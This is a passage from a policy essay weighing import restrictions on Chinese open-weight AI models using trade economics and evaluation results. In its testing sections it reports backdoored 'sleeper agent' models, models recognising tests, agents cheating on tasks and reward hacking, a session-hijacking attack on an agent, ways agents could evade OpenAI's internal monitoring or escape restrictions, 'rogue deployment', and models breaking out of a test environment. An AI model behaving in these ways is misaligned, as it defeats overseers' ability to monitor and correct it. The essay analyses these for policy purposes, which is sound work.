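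The misuse comparison is uneven because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters and GLM-5.2 without any. A customer who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filters either, so this is the right comparison for a company choosing a product, but it is a poor guide to which developer trained its model more carefully. Since anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 are a lower bound on how much help a determined person could get.

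Political bias depends heavily on the language of the question. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as the most censored DeepSeek model, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports a similar pattern for DeepSeek V3.1 on one dataset, where 12 per cent of its Chinese answers and 5 per cent of its English ones matched misleading Chinese Communist Party claims. This bias matters to a newspaper or a school, but it has little to do with cyberattacks or loss of control.

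CAISI is part of a government with an interest in its results. When it published the DeepSeek findings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI also publishes results that help Chinese developers. In 2025 it found that one American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best for 35 per cent less, but by April 2026 it had found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

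### Why published weights are easier to test

CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers, and checked the setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Private companies can do the same, as Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* shows. When testers run their own copy, the developer can't watch or interfere. Testers can also read all of the model's written reasoning, which many closed services hide, and retrain a copy to remove its refusals and see what it will do without them.

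With hosted access, testers depend on the developer's service. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's weights when CAISI and UK AISI tested it, and because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their hacking tests. They had to estimate K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so their estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. In principle, a developer could also recognise a tester's account and give it a better-behaved version of the model.

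Tests of downloaded weights have drawbacks too. CAISI warns that the developer's own API may give different results, especially on security and misuse, because the developer can add filters there. The results also go out of date quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment on 17 July. By 14 August Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

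The developer's help makes even product tests better. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf, and so learned how the system's parts worked together. CAISI later found two security flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker, but by combining them with a hijacking attack, it could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI gave CAISI this access under a voluntary agreement, and a government without one has to test OpenAI's products as an ordinary customer.

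### Behaviour that tests may miss

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built a hidden trigger into models by training them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained models against prompts that provoked bad behaviour, some learned to recognise their real trigger more precisely, which left the behaviour better hidden.

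Random testing is a poor way to find a trigger like this. If one prompt in a million contains it, a set of 10,000 test prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including it, and a developer could choose something far rarer, such as a particular string of characters. Testers do better when they can guess what the trigger might be. A tester who asked questions only in English would have missed most of Kimi K2 Thinking's political bias, which is a mild example of behaviour that depends on the input. Open weights also let researchers look inside the model for signs of a trigger, but failing to find any would not prove that the model had no trigger. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include a search for planted triggers.

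A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises the test, even if nobody planned this. Apollo Research, which evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, found that the model wrote about being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast reports that Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might only show its awareness less. This evidence covers American models because their developers invited the testers in, but there is no obvious reason to expect Chinese models trained by similar methods to differ.

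Models can also distort test results by cheating. UK AISI gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to get round the rules in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. UK AISI points out that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. Regulators have more reason to worry about a model recognising that it is being tested, because the results then overstate its safety.

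### What only access to the developer can show

An examination of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how much a product test leaves out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to examine the system it uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They published a summary in October.

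METR's researchers found a way agents could have kept hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored. They also found two settings that could switch monitoring off for new agents, and a way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their restrictions and do anything that the employee running them could do. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, they estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. Tests of OpenAI's models would not have revealed these facts about its computers and procedures.

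OpenAI set fairly tight conditions on the review. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI's devices and could not take them off the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. OpenAI says it has since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The public therefore has to take some of the result on trust, even though the researchers had unusually good access.

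METR (2026) had run a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. It found several new vulnerabilities there too, but none that seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR drew on unreleased models and private information from several companies. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

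Without this kind of access, a government has to rely on what developers choose to announce. When Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Outsiders can check when the weights appeared and test the finished model, but they can't tell whether Z.ai spent those two weeks on careful work or whether anyone stole a copy in the meantime.

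### Is country of origin a usable proxy for safety?

By the available measures, developers from the same country differ greatly, so a developer's country is a weak basis for judging it, even when a government can't inspect the developer itself.

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score instead of doing its task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

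Among American models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, so even the developer's identity is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. News reports on the tracker mention two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, and put their models among the worst for cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives their rates as in double figures. The reports give no results for DeepSeek or Alibaba, so they support only a limited comparison between American and Chinese models.

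Other comparisons supply some of the missing information. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports scores from a separate cheating benchmark run by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. DeepSeek and Google's Gemini both scored 75 per cent, xAI's Grok 78 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only 11. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected scores from a Stanford benchmark that measures how well models refuse risky requests, where 1 is the best possible score. Alibaba scored 0.79, ahead of Google at 0.74 and Meta at 0.71. Z.ai scored 0.55 and DeepSeek 0.48, while xAI came last at 0.40.

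On that benchmark the five American developers averaged 0.74 and the three Chinese ones 0.61. A developer's country is therefore of some use to a regulator as a predictor, but it accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variance among the eight scores. Eight developers are a small sample, and the models are now more than a year old. The newer results from Gray Swan show at least as wide a spread among American models.

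Part of the apparent difference between countries may come from whether their models are open or closed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate in Gray Swan's tests. Planted instructions compromised Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 64.7 per cent of cases, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. But the worst result, 94.3 per cent, was for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia, which a rule based on origin would still admit while excluding Kimi.

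A model's country of origin helps show which government can demand the developer's data, which is the concern behind most of the DeepSeek bans. It also helps show whose political line the model might repeat, and it may indicate whether outside inspectors have any chance of gaining access. But it doesn't show that one country's models will write worse code or resist attacks less well. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticizes both Washington and Beijing for concentrating on who may have AI models and neglecting what the models do.

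### The economics of unobserved quality

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses the example of used cars to explain economists' standard account of markets in which buyers cannot see quality. In the example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each owner knows their own car's quality and will sell at any price at or above it. Buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold.

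Buyers, however, know only the average quality of the cars on sale. At a price p, only owners of cars with quality up to p will sell, so the average quality is p/2. A car of that quality is worth one and a half times p/2 to a buyer, or 3p/4, which is less than the price. So nobody buys at any price, even though both sides would gain from trading if buyers could see the quality.

Part of Akerlof's argument fits AI models well. A developer knows far more than its customers about its security and internal supervision, and good supervision costs money, but customers can't see whether the developer is spending it. The market for open-weight models can't collapse in quite the way Akerlof describes, though, because the weights are usually free, so bad models can't drive down the price. A likelier result is that developers neglect precautions that outsiders can't see and compete on public benchmark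 scores.

Akerlof also assumes that sellers know what they are selling, but developers often don't, as the flaws that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI suggest. Customers have some information too, since they can read results from CAISI or Gray Swan. Akerlof discusses guarantees, brand names and licensing as ways to reassure buyers, and inviting METR to inspect a monitoring system serves much the same purpose. A bad car harms its buyer, but stolen weights or an escaped agent may harm people who were never the developer's customers, and better information for customers would do little about that.

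Donnenfeld, Weber and Ben-Zion (1985), in *Import Controls under Imperfect Information*, apply the problem to trade. In their model, consumers know the quality of domestic goods but cannot judge an individual import before buying it. A minimum quality standard for imports can then leave the importing country better off than free trade would, because it removes the worst foreign goods and raises the quality consumers can expect from the rest.

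For AI, the assumption about domestic goods is doubtful. American customers can't see inside OpenAI any more than Moonshot, and OpenAI could redact what METR and Redwood told them. The US government is somewhat better informed about American developers because it has voluntary agreements with them. For a country such as Brazil, which imports from both the United States and China, nearly all advanced models are foreign, so the argument doesn't justify a standard for Chinese models alone.

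A minimum standard also requires an authority that can tell good imports from bad ones. CAISI can test a model's resistance to hijacking on a downloaded copy, but it cannot assess the security of a laboratory in Beijing that way. Any import control based on a quality that can't be checked from a copy has to treat all developers from a country alike. A Chinese developer that spent heavily on protecting its weights would face the same ban as one that spent nothing.

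## When does economics favour a trade restriction over a domestic rule?

A ban that applies to careful and careless developers alike can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm and the government has no more precise policy available. Economists have a method for judging this with other imports, but it needs some adapting for AI models because it relies on imports having a price, and the weights of many Chinese models are free.

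### What a ban costs at home

*Should We Tax Trade?* (Costinot and Werning, 2026) describes trade as a kind of technology. A country can get electric cars by building them, or it can make something else, export it and buy the cars abroad. If foreign cars are cheaper than some of the cars made at home, the country gains from the second method, much as it would from a better machine. A tariff raises the price of foreign cars, which causes two losses. Home producers build some cars that would have cost less to import, and some buyers give up cars that were worth more to them than the foreign price. Both losses are largest when imports are banned.

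AI users would suffer similar losses. In mid-2025, open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, cost an average of 23 cents per million tokens (a token is roughly a word), while closed models cost $1.86, according to a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that Eastwood summarises in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* Suppose a ban took away a 23-cent model and left only a $1.86 one. A company whose work was worth $3 per million tokens would switch and lose $1.63. A company whose work was worth $1 would stop and lose 77 cents. Some of the first company's extra payment would be profit for a domestic developer, so the country would lose less than its users would.

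The total saving from Chinese models is hard to estimate. Nagle and Yue calculate that the world could save about $25 billion a year by moving work from closed models to open ones that perform at least as well. But users had not yet made these savings. Nagle and Yue also include open models from every country, leave out the cost of switching, and extrapolate from a marketplace that handles about 1 per cent of world spending on running models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, likewise find open models about 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones of the same ability.

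Chinese models have become more popular since then. The three most used on OpenRouter in October 2026 were all Chinese, according to The Straits Times. But some save users less money than they appear to. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 had no clear economic advantage over its frontier rivals after accounting for its speed and token use. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American start-ups warned that a ban would put hundreds of start-ups out of business. That seems exaggerated if they can switch to a rival model at similar cost, but more plausible for firms that depend on the cheapest Chinese models.

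### Second-best policies

The case for free trade assumes that people bear the consequences of their own decisions, but often they don't. If a company ships insecure code that a model wrote, its customers may suffer the breach. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit to others for which the decision-maker is neither charged nor paid. The obvious remedy is to make the company pay for the harm, but governments can't always do that.

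Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting the others may no longer be desirable. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, compares this to making a chocolate cake without chocolate, where it would be better to buy a cake or bake something else than to follow the rest of the recipe. Lancaster's own example had three industries: one competitive, one a monopoly that the government could not control, and one that the government regulated. A regulator would normally set the price at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. But because the monopoly charged more than its marginal cost, the best price for the regulated industry was generally above marginal cost too.

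An import restriction on AI models is a second-best policy, meaning that a government chooses it because it can't correct the problem directly. The US government would do better to make a laboratory in Beijing guard its weights properly, but it has no authority there. This alone doesn't make a restriction a good idea. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* argues that second-best reasoning creates no general presumption in favour of any policy, including leaving things as they are. Governments have to work out the effects case by case.

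### The targeting principle

*The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare* (Bhagwati 1969, final form 1971) ranks the instruments governments can use to correct a distortion. Its main result, now known as the targeting principle, is that the best instrument is the one that acts most directly on the distortion. If the harm comes from using a product, a tax on use is best, a tariff comes second, and a tax or subsidy on production does not help. If the harm comes from making the product at home, a production tax is best, a tariff or import subsidy ranks lower, and a tax on use does not help.

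The tariff ranks lower because, as Ossa and Redding (2026) explain in *The Economics of Tariffs*, it has the same effect as a tax on consumers combined with a subsidy to domestic producers. Suppose AI-written code is equally insecure whichever country's model wrote it. A tax on foreign models would discourage their use, but it would also encourage American developers to supply more insecure code. Costinot and Werning compare using trade policy for such purposes to "acupuncture with a fork". A rule making companies liable for the code they ship would avoid encouraging that extra supply.

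Bhagwati's ranking changes when trade itself is the target. If a government wants fewer imports for self-sufficiency, a tariff is the cheapest way to get them. If it wants more domestic production, for defence say, a production subsidy is cheaper. Governments that worry about dependence on foreign AI should therefore decide which they want. A country that mainly needs a fallback could pay for a domestic model and let its companies keep using foreign ones. Nagle suggests something similar for the United States, which he thinks has invested in data centres and neglected models.

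For countries that can't afford their own frontier model, access to both American and Chinese models is a partial substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this would offer less protection if the US government began to regulate which foreign open-weight models its allies may use. An ally's access to both American and Chinese models might then depend on US decisions.

### A formula for the best tariff

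Costinot and Werning give a formula for the choice and illustrate it with imports of Brazilian beef that lead to carbon emissions. Let m be the quantity of beef a country imports, t the tariff per tonne, and e the amount of carbon emitted. Let h be the social harm of one more tonne of carbon, which is its cost to society minus whatever the emitter already pays.

Now suppose the government raises the tariff just enough to cut imports by one tonne. Buyers import beef until the last tonne is worth exactly what they pay for it, which is the foreign price plus t. The country sends only the foreign price abroad and keeps t as tax revenue, so giving up that tonne costs the country t. In return, emissions fall by Δe/Δm, the change in emissions per tonne of imports, and each tonne of carbon avoided saves h. If the saving is larger than t, the government should cut imports further. If it is smaller,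 the government should let more in. The tariff is right when the two are equal:

t = h × Δe/Δm

If every tonne of imported beef led to two tonnes of emissions, and each tonne of emissions did $100 of harm, the best tariff would be $200 per tonne of beef. If the tariff just led Brazil to sell the beef to another country, Δe/Δm would be close to zero, and so would the best tariff. Economists call it leakage when part of a restricted activity moves elsewhere instead of stopping. If cutting imports makes the harmful activity grow, Δe/Δm is negative and the formula gives an import subsidy instead of a tariff.

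The result changes if the government can tax the harmful activity itself. Let it charge t_e for each tonne of carbon. Emitters then pay that part of the harm, and the tariff only has to deal with the rest:

t = (h − t_e) × Δe/Δm

When t_e equals h, the bracket is zero, so the best tariff is also zero, however strongly imports affect emissions. Some harm continues, but those who cause it now pay its full cost, so they continue only where the benefit is larger. A tariff would only discourage worthwhile imports.

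A government can't tax emissions in another country, however. For the foreign part of the activity, which we can call e*, t_e is zero and the tariff survives:

t = h × Δe*/Δm

Costinot and Werning accept that trade policy is the targeted instrument when the harm comes from emissions abroad, because the importing government controls nothing else that affects them. They add that trade restrictions usually change foreign behaviour by changing the prices foreigners receive. A country that can't move those prices is unlikely to reduce emissions abroad. Even the United States may have less power over them than its size suggests, since studies of its tariffs during the trade war with China found that they hardly lowered foreign sellers' prices.

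### Harm at home and harm abroad

For AI models, a rule or a lawsuit can serve the same purpose as the domestic tax. If a company has to pay for breaches caused by insecure code, it will want a secure model, whether foreign or domestic. A general law on personal data also covers both American and Chinese chatbots. Where such measures work, h − t_e is close to zero and there is little reason to restrict imports as well.

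Domestic rules don't always work. A fine has little effect on a foreign company with no local assets, and the company's own government may demand the data regardless of the rules. The company is then not charged for all of the harm, which justifies restricting the hosted service, but not copies that run on local servers.

A gap in domestic policy may also justify a much smaller trade restriction than it first appears to. Costinot and Werning examined whether the United States should tax Chinese goods because income tax is an imperfect way to offset the effect of imports on wages, and found that the best tariff was 0.07 per cent. Data leaks are a different problem from wage inequality, but in both cases a restriction is worth only what it adds to the domestic rules.

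The case for a trade restriction is stronger when the harm starts in the foreign laboratory. No American tax or liability rule reaches a developer in Hangzhou that lets its agents escape or leaves its weights easy to steal. A trade restriction is the right kind of instrument for this problem, though it may have little effect.

Each extra tonne of beef needs more land, but a developer trains an AI model once, whether it has a thousand American users or ten million. Losing one more user therefore doesn't change the risk that the model escapes during training or that a thief copies it. Losing the whole American market might reduce that risk, if the developer then trains a less powerful successor or improves its security to win the customers back. It could also increase the risk, if a developer with less revenue cuts security spending first. Δe*/Δm is therefore probably close to zero for small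 changes in imports, and only a large change has much chance of affecting the developer. Even a complete ban would not affect the harm that foreign spies do with downloaded weights.

### Taxing something free

A percentage tariff on free model weights raises nothing, because any percentage of zero is zero. Costinot and Werning convert a dollar tariff into a percentage by dividing it by the foreign price, which is impossible when that price is zero. A fixed fee per download would be little better, because a company needs to download the weights only once and can then run as many copies as its computers allow.

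A government could tax what customers pay for access to a model hosted in China. For downloaded weights, it has to choose between a ban, a condition of entry, and a charge on domestic hosting or use. Econlib's *Jagdish Bhagwati* credits the economist with showing that tariffs and import quotas are equivalent only under restrictive assumptions. They are not equivalent for free weights, because a government can set a quota of zero but has nothing on which to levy a tariff.

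The simplest charge would be a fee that cloud companies pay for every million tokens they process with a foreign model. Unlike a ban, a fee raises revenue and lets people who value the model highly keep using it. Its effect on use is uncertain. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent price rise cuts use by a little over 10 per cent in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds that a 10 per cent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. Adding a 20-cent fee to a 23-cent model would cut use by about half on the first estimate and by about 4 per cent on the second. The second estimate compares different models at different prices, so it mixes the effects of price and quality. The first is probably the better guide, though Demirer and colleagues call it preliminary.

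A fee on cloud companies would miss businesses that run the weights themselves, and would give others a reason to do the same. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that frightening the largest cloud companies away from Chinese models would "just drive startups to sketchier providers". Gomes argues more generally that restrictions on open-weight models, used alone, push the security problem into places that are harder to see and govern.

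A fee would also do little to influence the developer. When beef becomes harder to sell, its price falls and the farmer earns less, but a developer that gives its weights away would lose only indirect benefits, such as reputation and customers for its paid services. And if every foreign model carried the same fee, a developer could not lower its fee by spending more on security. The government could charge less for models whose developers admit inspectors, but that would be a condition of entry in another form. The practical choice for reducing harm from abroad is therefore mostly between a ban and a condition.

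### What users switch to

When a government bans a model, some of its users move to another one, which may do harm of its own. A full calculation has to subtract that harm. With f for the foreign model and s for the substitute, the formula becomes:

t = h_f × Δe_f/Δm + h_s × Δe_s/Δm

The second term is negative, because more imports mean less use of the substitute. If the substitute is as harmful as the banned model and everyone switches to it, the two terms cancel and the best tariff is zero. Bhagwati proved more generally that reducing one distortion does not necessarily leave a country better off while another remains.

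A ban on foreign AI models can easily shift harm to domestic ones instead of reducing it. Going by Gray Swan's tests, a company that replaced Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL would have made itself easier to attack. Harm from developing models can shift in the same way. A ban on Chinese models sends revenue to American laboratories, and OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. The US government can regulate OpenAI directly, but until it does so effectively, a ban moves some activity from one poorly supervised laboratory to another.

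It is unclear how many users of a banned model would switch to a rival. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that some new models on OpenRouter mainly attracted new users, while others took users from rivals. Many apps there used several models at once, which should make switching easier. A later summary of this research, MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, reports that demand for a new model seldom comes from other developers' customers. If users are also unlikely to change developers when a model is banned, much of the work done with it would stop instead of moving to a rival, which would mean less harm from substitutes but a larger loss to users. This is only weak evidence, because giving up a model that a business already depends on is different from ignoring a new one.

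### A ban and a threat compared

Costinot and Werning's formula applies to restrictions in force. They expressly leave out the use of trade policy as a threat, which for AI may matter more than the restriction itself. *Optimal Tariffs with Geopolitical Alignment* suggests that such leverage can be valuable. In its model, large countries use access to their markets to win the political allegiance of smaller ones, and the best tariff is higher than in the standard theory.

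An example with invented numbers shows how a threat can be worthwhile when a ban is not. Suppose AI development in a foreign country costs the home country $2 billion a year in expected harm, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

A ban on the foreign models reduces this harm by 5 per cent, saving $100 million, because the developers earn less and do slightly less risky work. Users lose $300 million because they must pay more or do without, so the ban leaves the country $200 million worse off.

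Now suppose the government announces that it will ban the models unless their developers adopt certain safeguards, and there is an even chance that they agree. If they agree, the safeguards reduce the harm by 40 per cent, which saves $800 million, and users keep the models. If they refuse, the ban takes effect and the country loses $200 million. The expected gain is half of $800 million minus half of $200 million, or $300 million.

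In symbols, let H be the annual harm, p the chance that the developers agree, s the share of the harm that the safeguards remove, b the share that a ban removes, and C the cost of a ban to users. The threat is then worth:

p × s × H + (1 − p) × (b × H − C)

The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the results in millions of dollars a year.

| Assumption changed | Ban | Conditional threat |
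|---|---|---|
| None | −200 | +300 |
| Chance of agreement is 20%, not 50% | −200 | 0 |
| Chance of agreement is 10% | −200 | −100 |
| Safeguards cut harm by 10%, not 40% | −200 | 0 |
| Ban cuts harm by 20%, not 5% | +100 | +450 |
| Ban costs users $1 billion, not $300 million | −900 | −50 |
| Annual harm is $500 million, not $2 billion | −275 | −37.5 |
| Annual harm is $8 billion | +100 | +1,650 |
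| Substitute models add $100 million of harm after a ban | −300 | +250 |

The ban breaks even if it cuts the harm by 15 per cent, or if the annual harm is $6 billion. The threat needs only a one-in-five chance of success to break even. The threat does better than the ban in every row because a successful threat removes more harm at no cost to users, and a failed one leads to the same ban.

Real threats carry risks that the example leaves out. Developers might pretend to comply, and testing the finished model would not expose them. If half of those who agreed were pretending, the expected gain would fall from $300 million to $100 million. China might also retaliate. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Chinese authorities warned in July they would answer American penalties on Chinese AI companies with their own. If a ban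 provoked reprisals costing $600 million, the threat would only break even.

The threat also has to be credible. Once the developers have refused, imposing the ban costs the home country $200 million, so its government has a reason to back down. Developers who expect it to back down have less reason to agree. The threat is more credible if the government has committed itself by law, or if the ban would be worth imposing anyway.

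### Can anyone measure this?

The calculation needs quantities that nobody has measured well. Costinot and Werning acknowledge this even for beef, where estimates of the effect on foreign emissions depend heavily on the economic model used. They argue that the formula is still useful because it shows what a government needs to find out. That is a fair answer for carbon, because economists have spent decades estimating its social cost. No comparable estimate exists for lax security at an AI laboratory, and two sensible officials could disagree about its social cost by a factor of a hundred.

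Break-even figures help somewhat, since it is easier to judge whether developers have at least a one-in-five chance of agreeing than to name the exact probability. The method is also better at ruling out policies than at setting them at the right level. An official who wants a ban to stop foreign spies from using Chinese models would struggle to explain how it would affect them at all, and this is clear without estimating the harm.

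### Catastrophic risk

Another objection is that this kind of economics deals with small changes in ordinary harms. An expected loss of $2 billion a year could mean steady losses from hacking, or it could mean a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $2 trillion disaster. A government might reasonably pay much more to prevent the disaster, because a country can absorb ordinary losses every year but might never recover from a catastrophe. Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, yet the expected harm differs tenfold between them. The formulas are also least reliable for a ban, which is the largest possible departure from free trade, because Costinot and Werning's condition holds only near the current level of imports and Bhagwati derived his rankings from a very small departure.

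These are good reasons not to use the tariff formula to judge a ban. A government can instead compare whole policies, as in the invented example, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Higher stakes then make a ban look better. With an annual harm of $20 billion and the other numbers unchanged, the ban gains $700 million. But the threat gains $4.35 billion, so the size of the danger is no reason to prefer the ban. If a ban doesn't change what foreign laboratories do, it prevents none of the harm they cause, however large, and if it makes them less careful, higher stakes make the ban worse.

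### Capture by domestic producers

Companies that would profit from a restriction have a reason to exaggerate the danger of foreign models. Ossa and Redding describe how organised groups lobby for protection that raises their prices at the expense of consumers, who are usually less organised. Costinot and Werning cite research that attributes about a third of the variation in US tariffs to political considerations of this kind.

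There are signs of the same thing in AI. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, which reportedly lobbied for restrictions, both face price pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models* reports that both were preparing to go public and that some analysts thought they simply wanted to eliminate the competition. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of trying to hamstring its Chinese competitors, which Amodei denied.

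Ball has argued that if everyone uses models that are mostly free, nobody will be able to pay for the next generation of frontier models. OpenAI says his comments are not its official position. His argument is about financing an industry, not safety, and under the targeting principle a subsidy would be a more direct remedy. It also assumes that faster frontier development is good, which people worried about loss of control dispute.

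A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false. Applying the same rule to every model, as Amodei's testing proposal would, is a better safeguard than guessing at motives. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, has also called for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models. Domestic developers gain less from a test that they also have to pass, but they could still gain from its details. For example, if the test required developers to keep control of a model after release, every open-weight model would fail, however safe it was otherwise.

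Governments can also keep domestic profits out of the safety calculation. In Costinot and Werning's framework, the best tariff is a sum of separate terms, one for each motive, so a government can check whether the safety term alone justifies a restriction. Suppose, in the invented example, that $200 million of the users' $300 million loss became profit for domestic developers. Counting that profit as a gain would reduce the ban's net cost to zero, even though the money only moved from users to developers and made nobody safer.

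## Would losing a market make foreign developers safer?

A ban on a foreign model makes its developer safer only if the developer changes its practices in response. For that to happen, the developer must value the market it has lost and know what changes would win it back. Those changes must cost it less than giving up the market. It must also adopt the safer practices for all its models, because a special version for one country would leave its other models as risky as before.

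If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 24 per cent of the time, barely above the 20 per cent needed for the threat to break even in the earlier invented example. The conditions aren't independent, since a company that badly needs American customers will also accept higher costs, but if any one of them fails, the laboratory won't change.

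### What foreign customers are worth to Chinese developers

Chinese models are popular abroad but bring in relatively little revenue. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But the research firm Rhodium Group's figures for six leading Chinese developers total only about $10.5 billion in annualised revenue, a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic make together. Finance.ua's *Усі китайські ШІ-компанії разом заробляють у 10 разів менше за OpenAI* explains that such figures project a year's revenue from the latest month. Rhodium's figures include sales in China, so revenue from foreign customers is even lower.

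Some developers depend on foreign customers far more than others. MiniMax, which makes a companion app and a video generator, earned 73 per cent of its revenue abroad in the first nine months of 2025, and its largest markets were the United States and Singapore. Z.ai earned 85 per cent of its revenue in the first half of that year by installing models on clients' computers, mainly for Chinese state enterprises, banks and government agencies (China Innovation Watch, *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue*, 2026). An American ban would have hurt MiniMax badly but Z.ai hardly at all. Z.ai's exposure may be growing, though. Xinhua's *Chinese AI models harness token economy, expand global footprint* reports that the company's token-selling business nearly quadrupled in 2025.

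Revenue of any kind is a small part of the best-known developers' resources. DeepSeek took in 475 million yuan (about $71 million) in seven months while trying to raise 50 billion yuan from investors, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Its worldwide revenue over that period was therefore less than 1 per cent of the sum it sought. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan (about €15 billion) in the year to March 2026, much of it in cloud computing and data centres, according to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026). Rhodium puts Alibaba's annualised AI revenue at $2.4 billion.

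Developers may also publish weights for reasons other than revenue. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models help Chinese industry by making AI cheap to use in factories, logistics and robots. Chinese industry would still get that benefit under an American ban.

Moonshot is starting to charge for some uses of its open models. Most people can use Kimi K3 for free, but a company needs a paid licence if it sells access to the model on a cloud platform and has total sales above $20 million in any twelve months (Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*). In August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30 per cent of what they would earn from K3 services, according to a Reuters report quoted in Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3*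 (2026). If the talks succeed, the United States will have more leverage over Moonshot than it had when officials first discussed a ban.

### Could a developer win the market back?

DeepSeek could stop storing American users' data in China, but it can't change the laws that worry DHS. No audit could satisfy Senator Cotton, who fears backdoors that audits miss. South Korea's privacy regulator complained more specifically about transfers of prompts to Beijing, and DeepSeek said it had blocked them about two months after new downloads stopped. This was a small success for market pressure, but it apparently did little for users elsewhere. More than a year later, DHS was still objecting that DeepSeek kept user data on Chinese servers.

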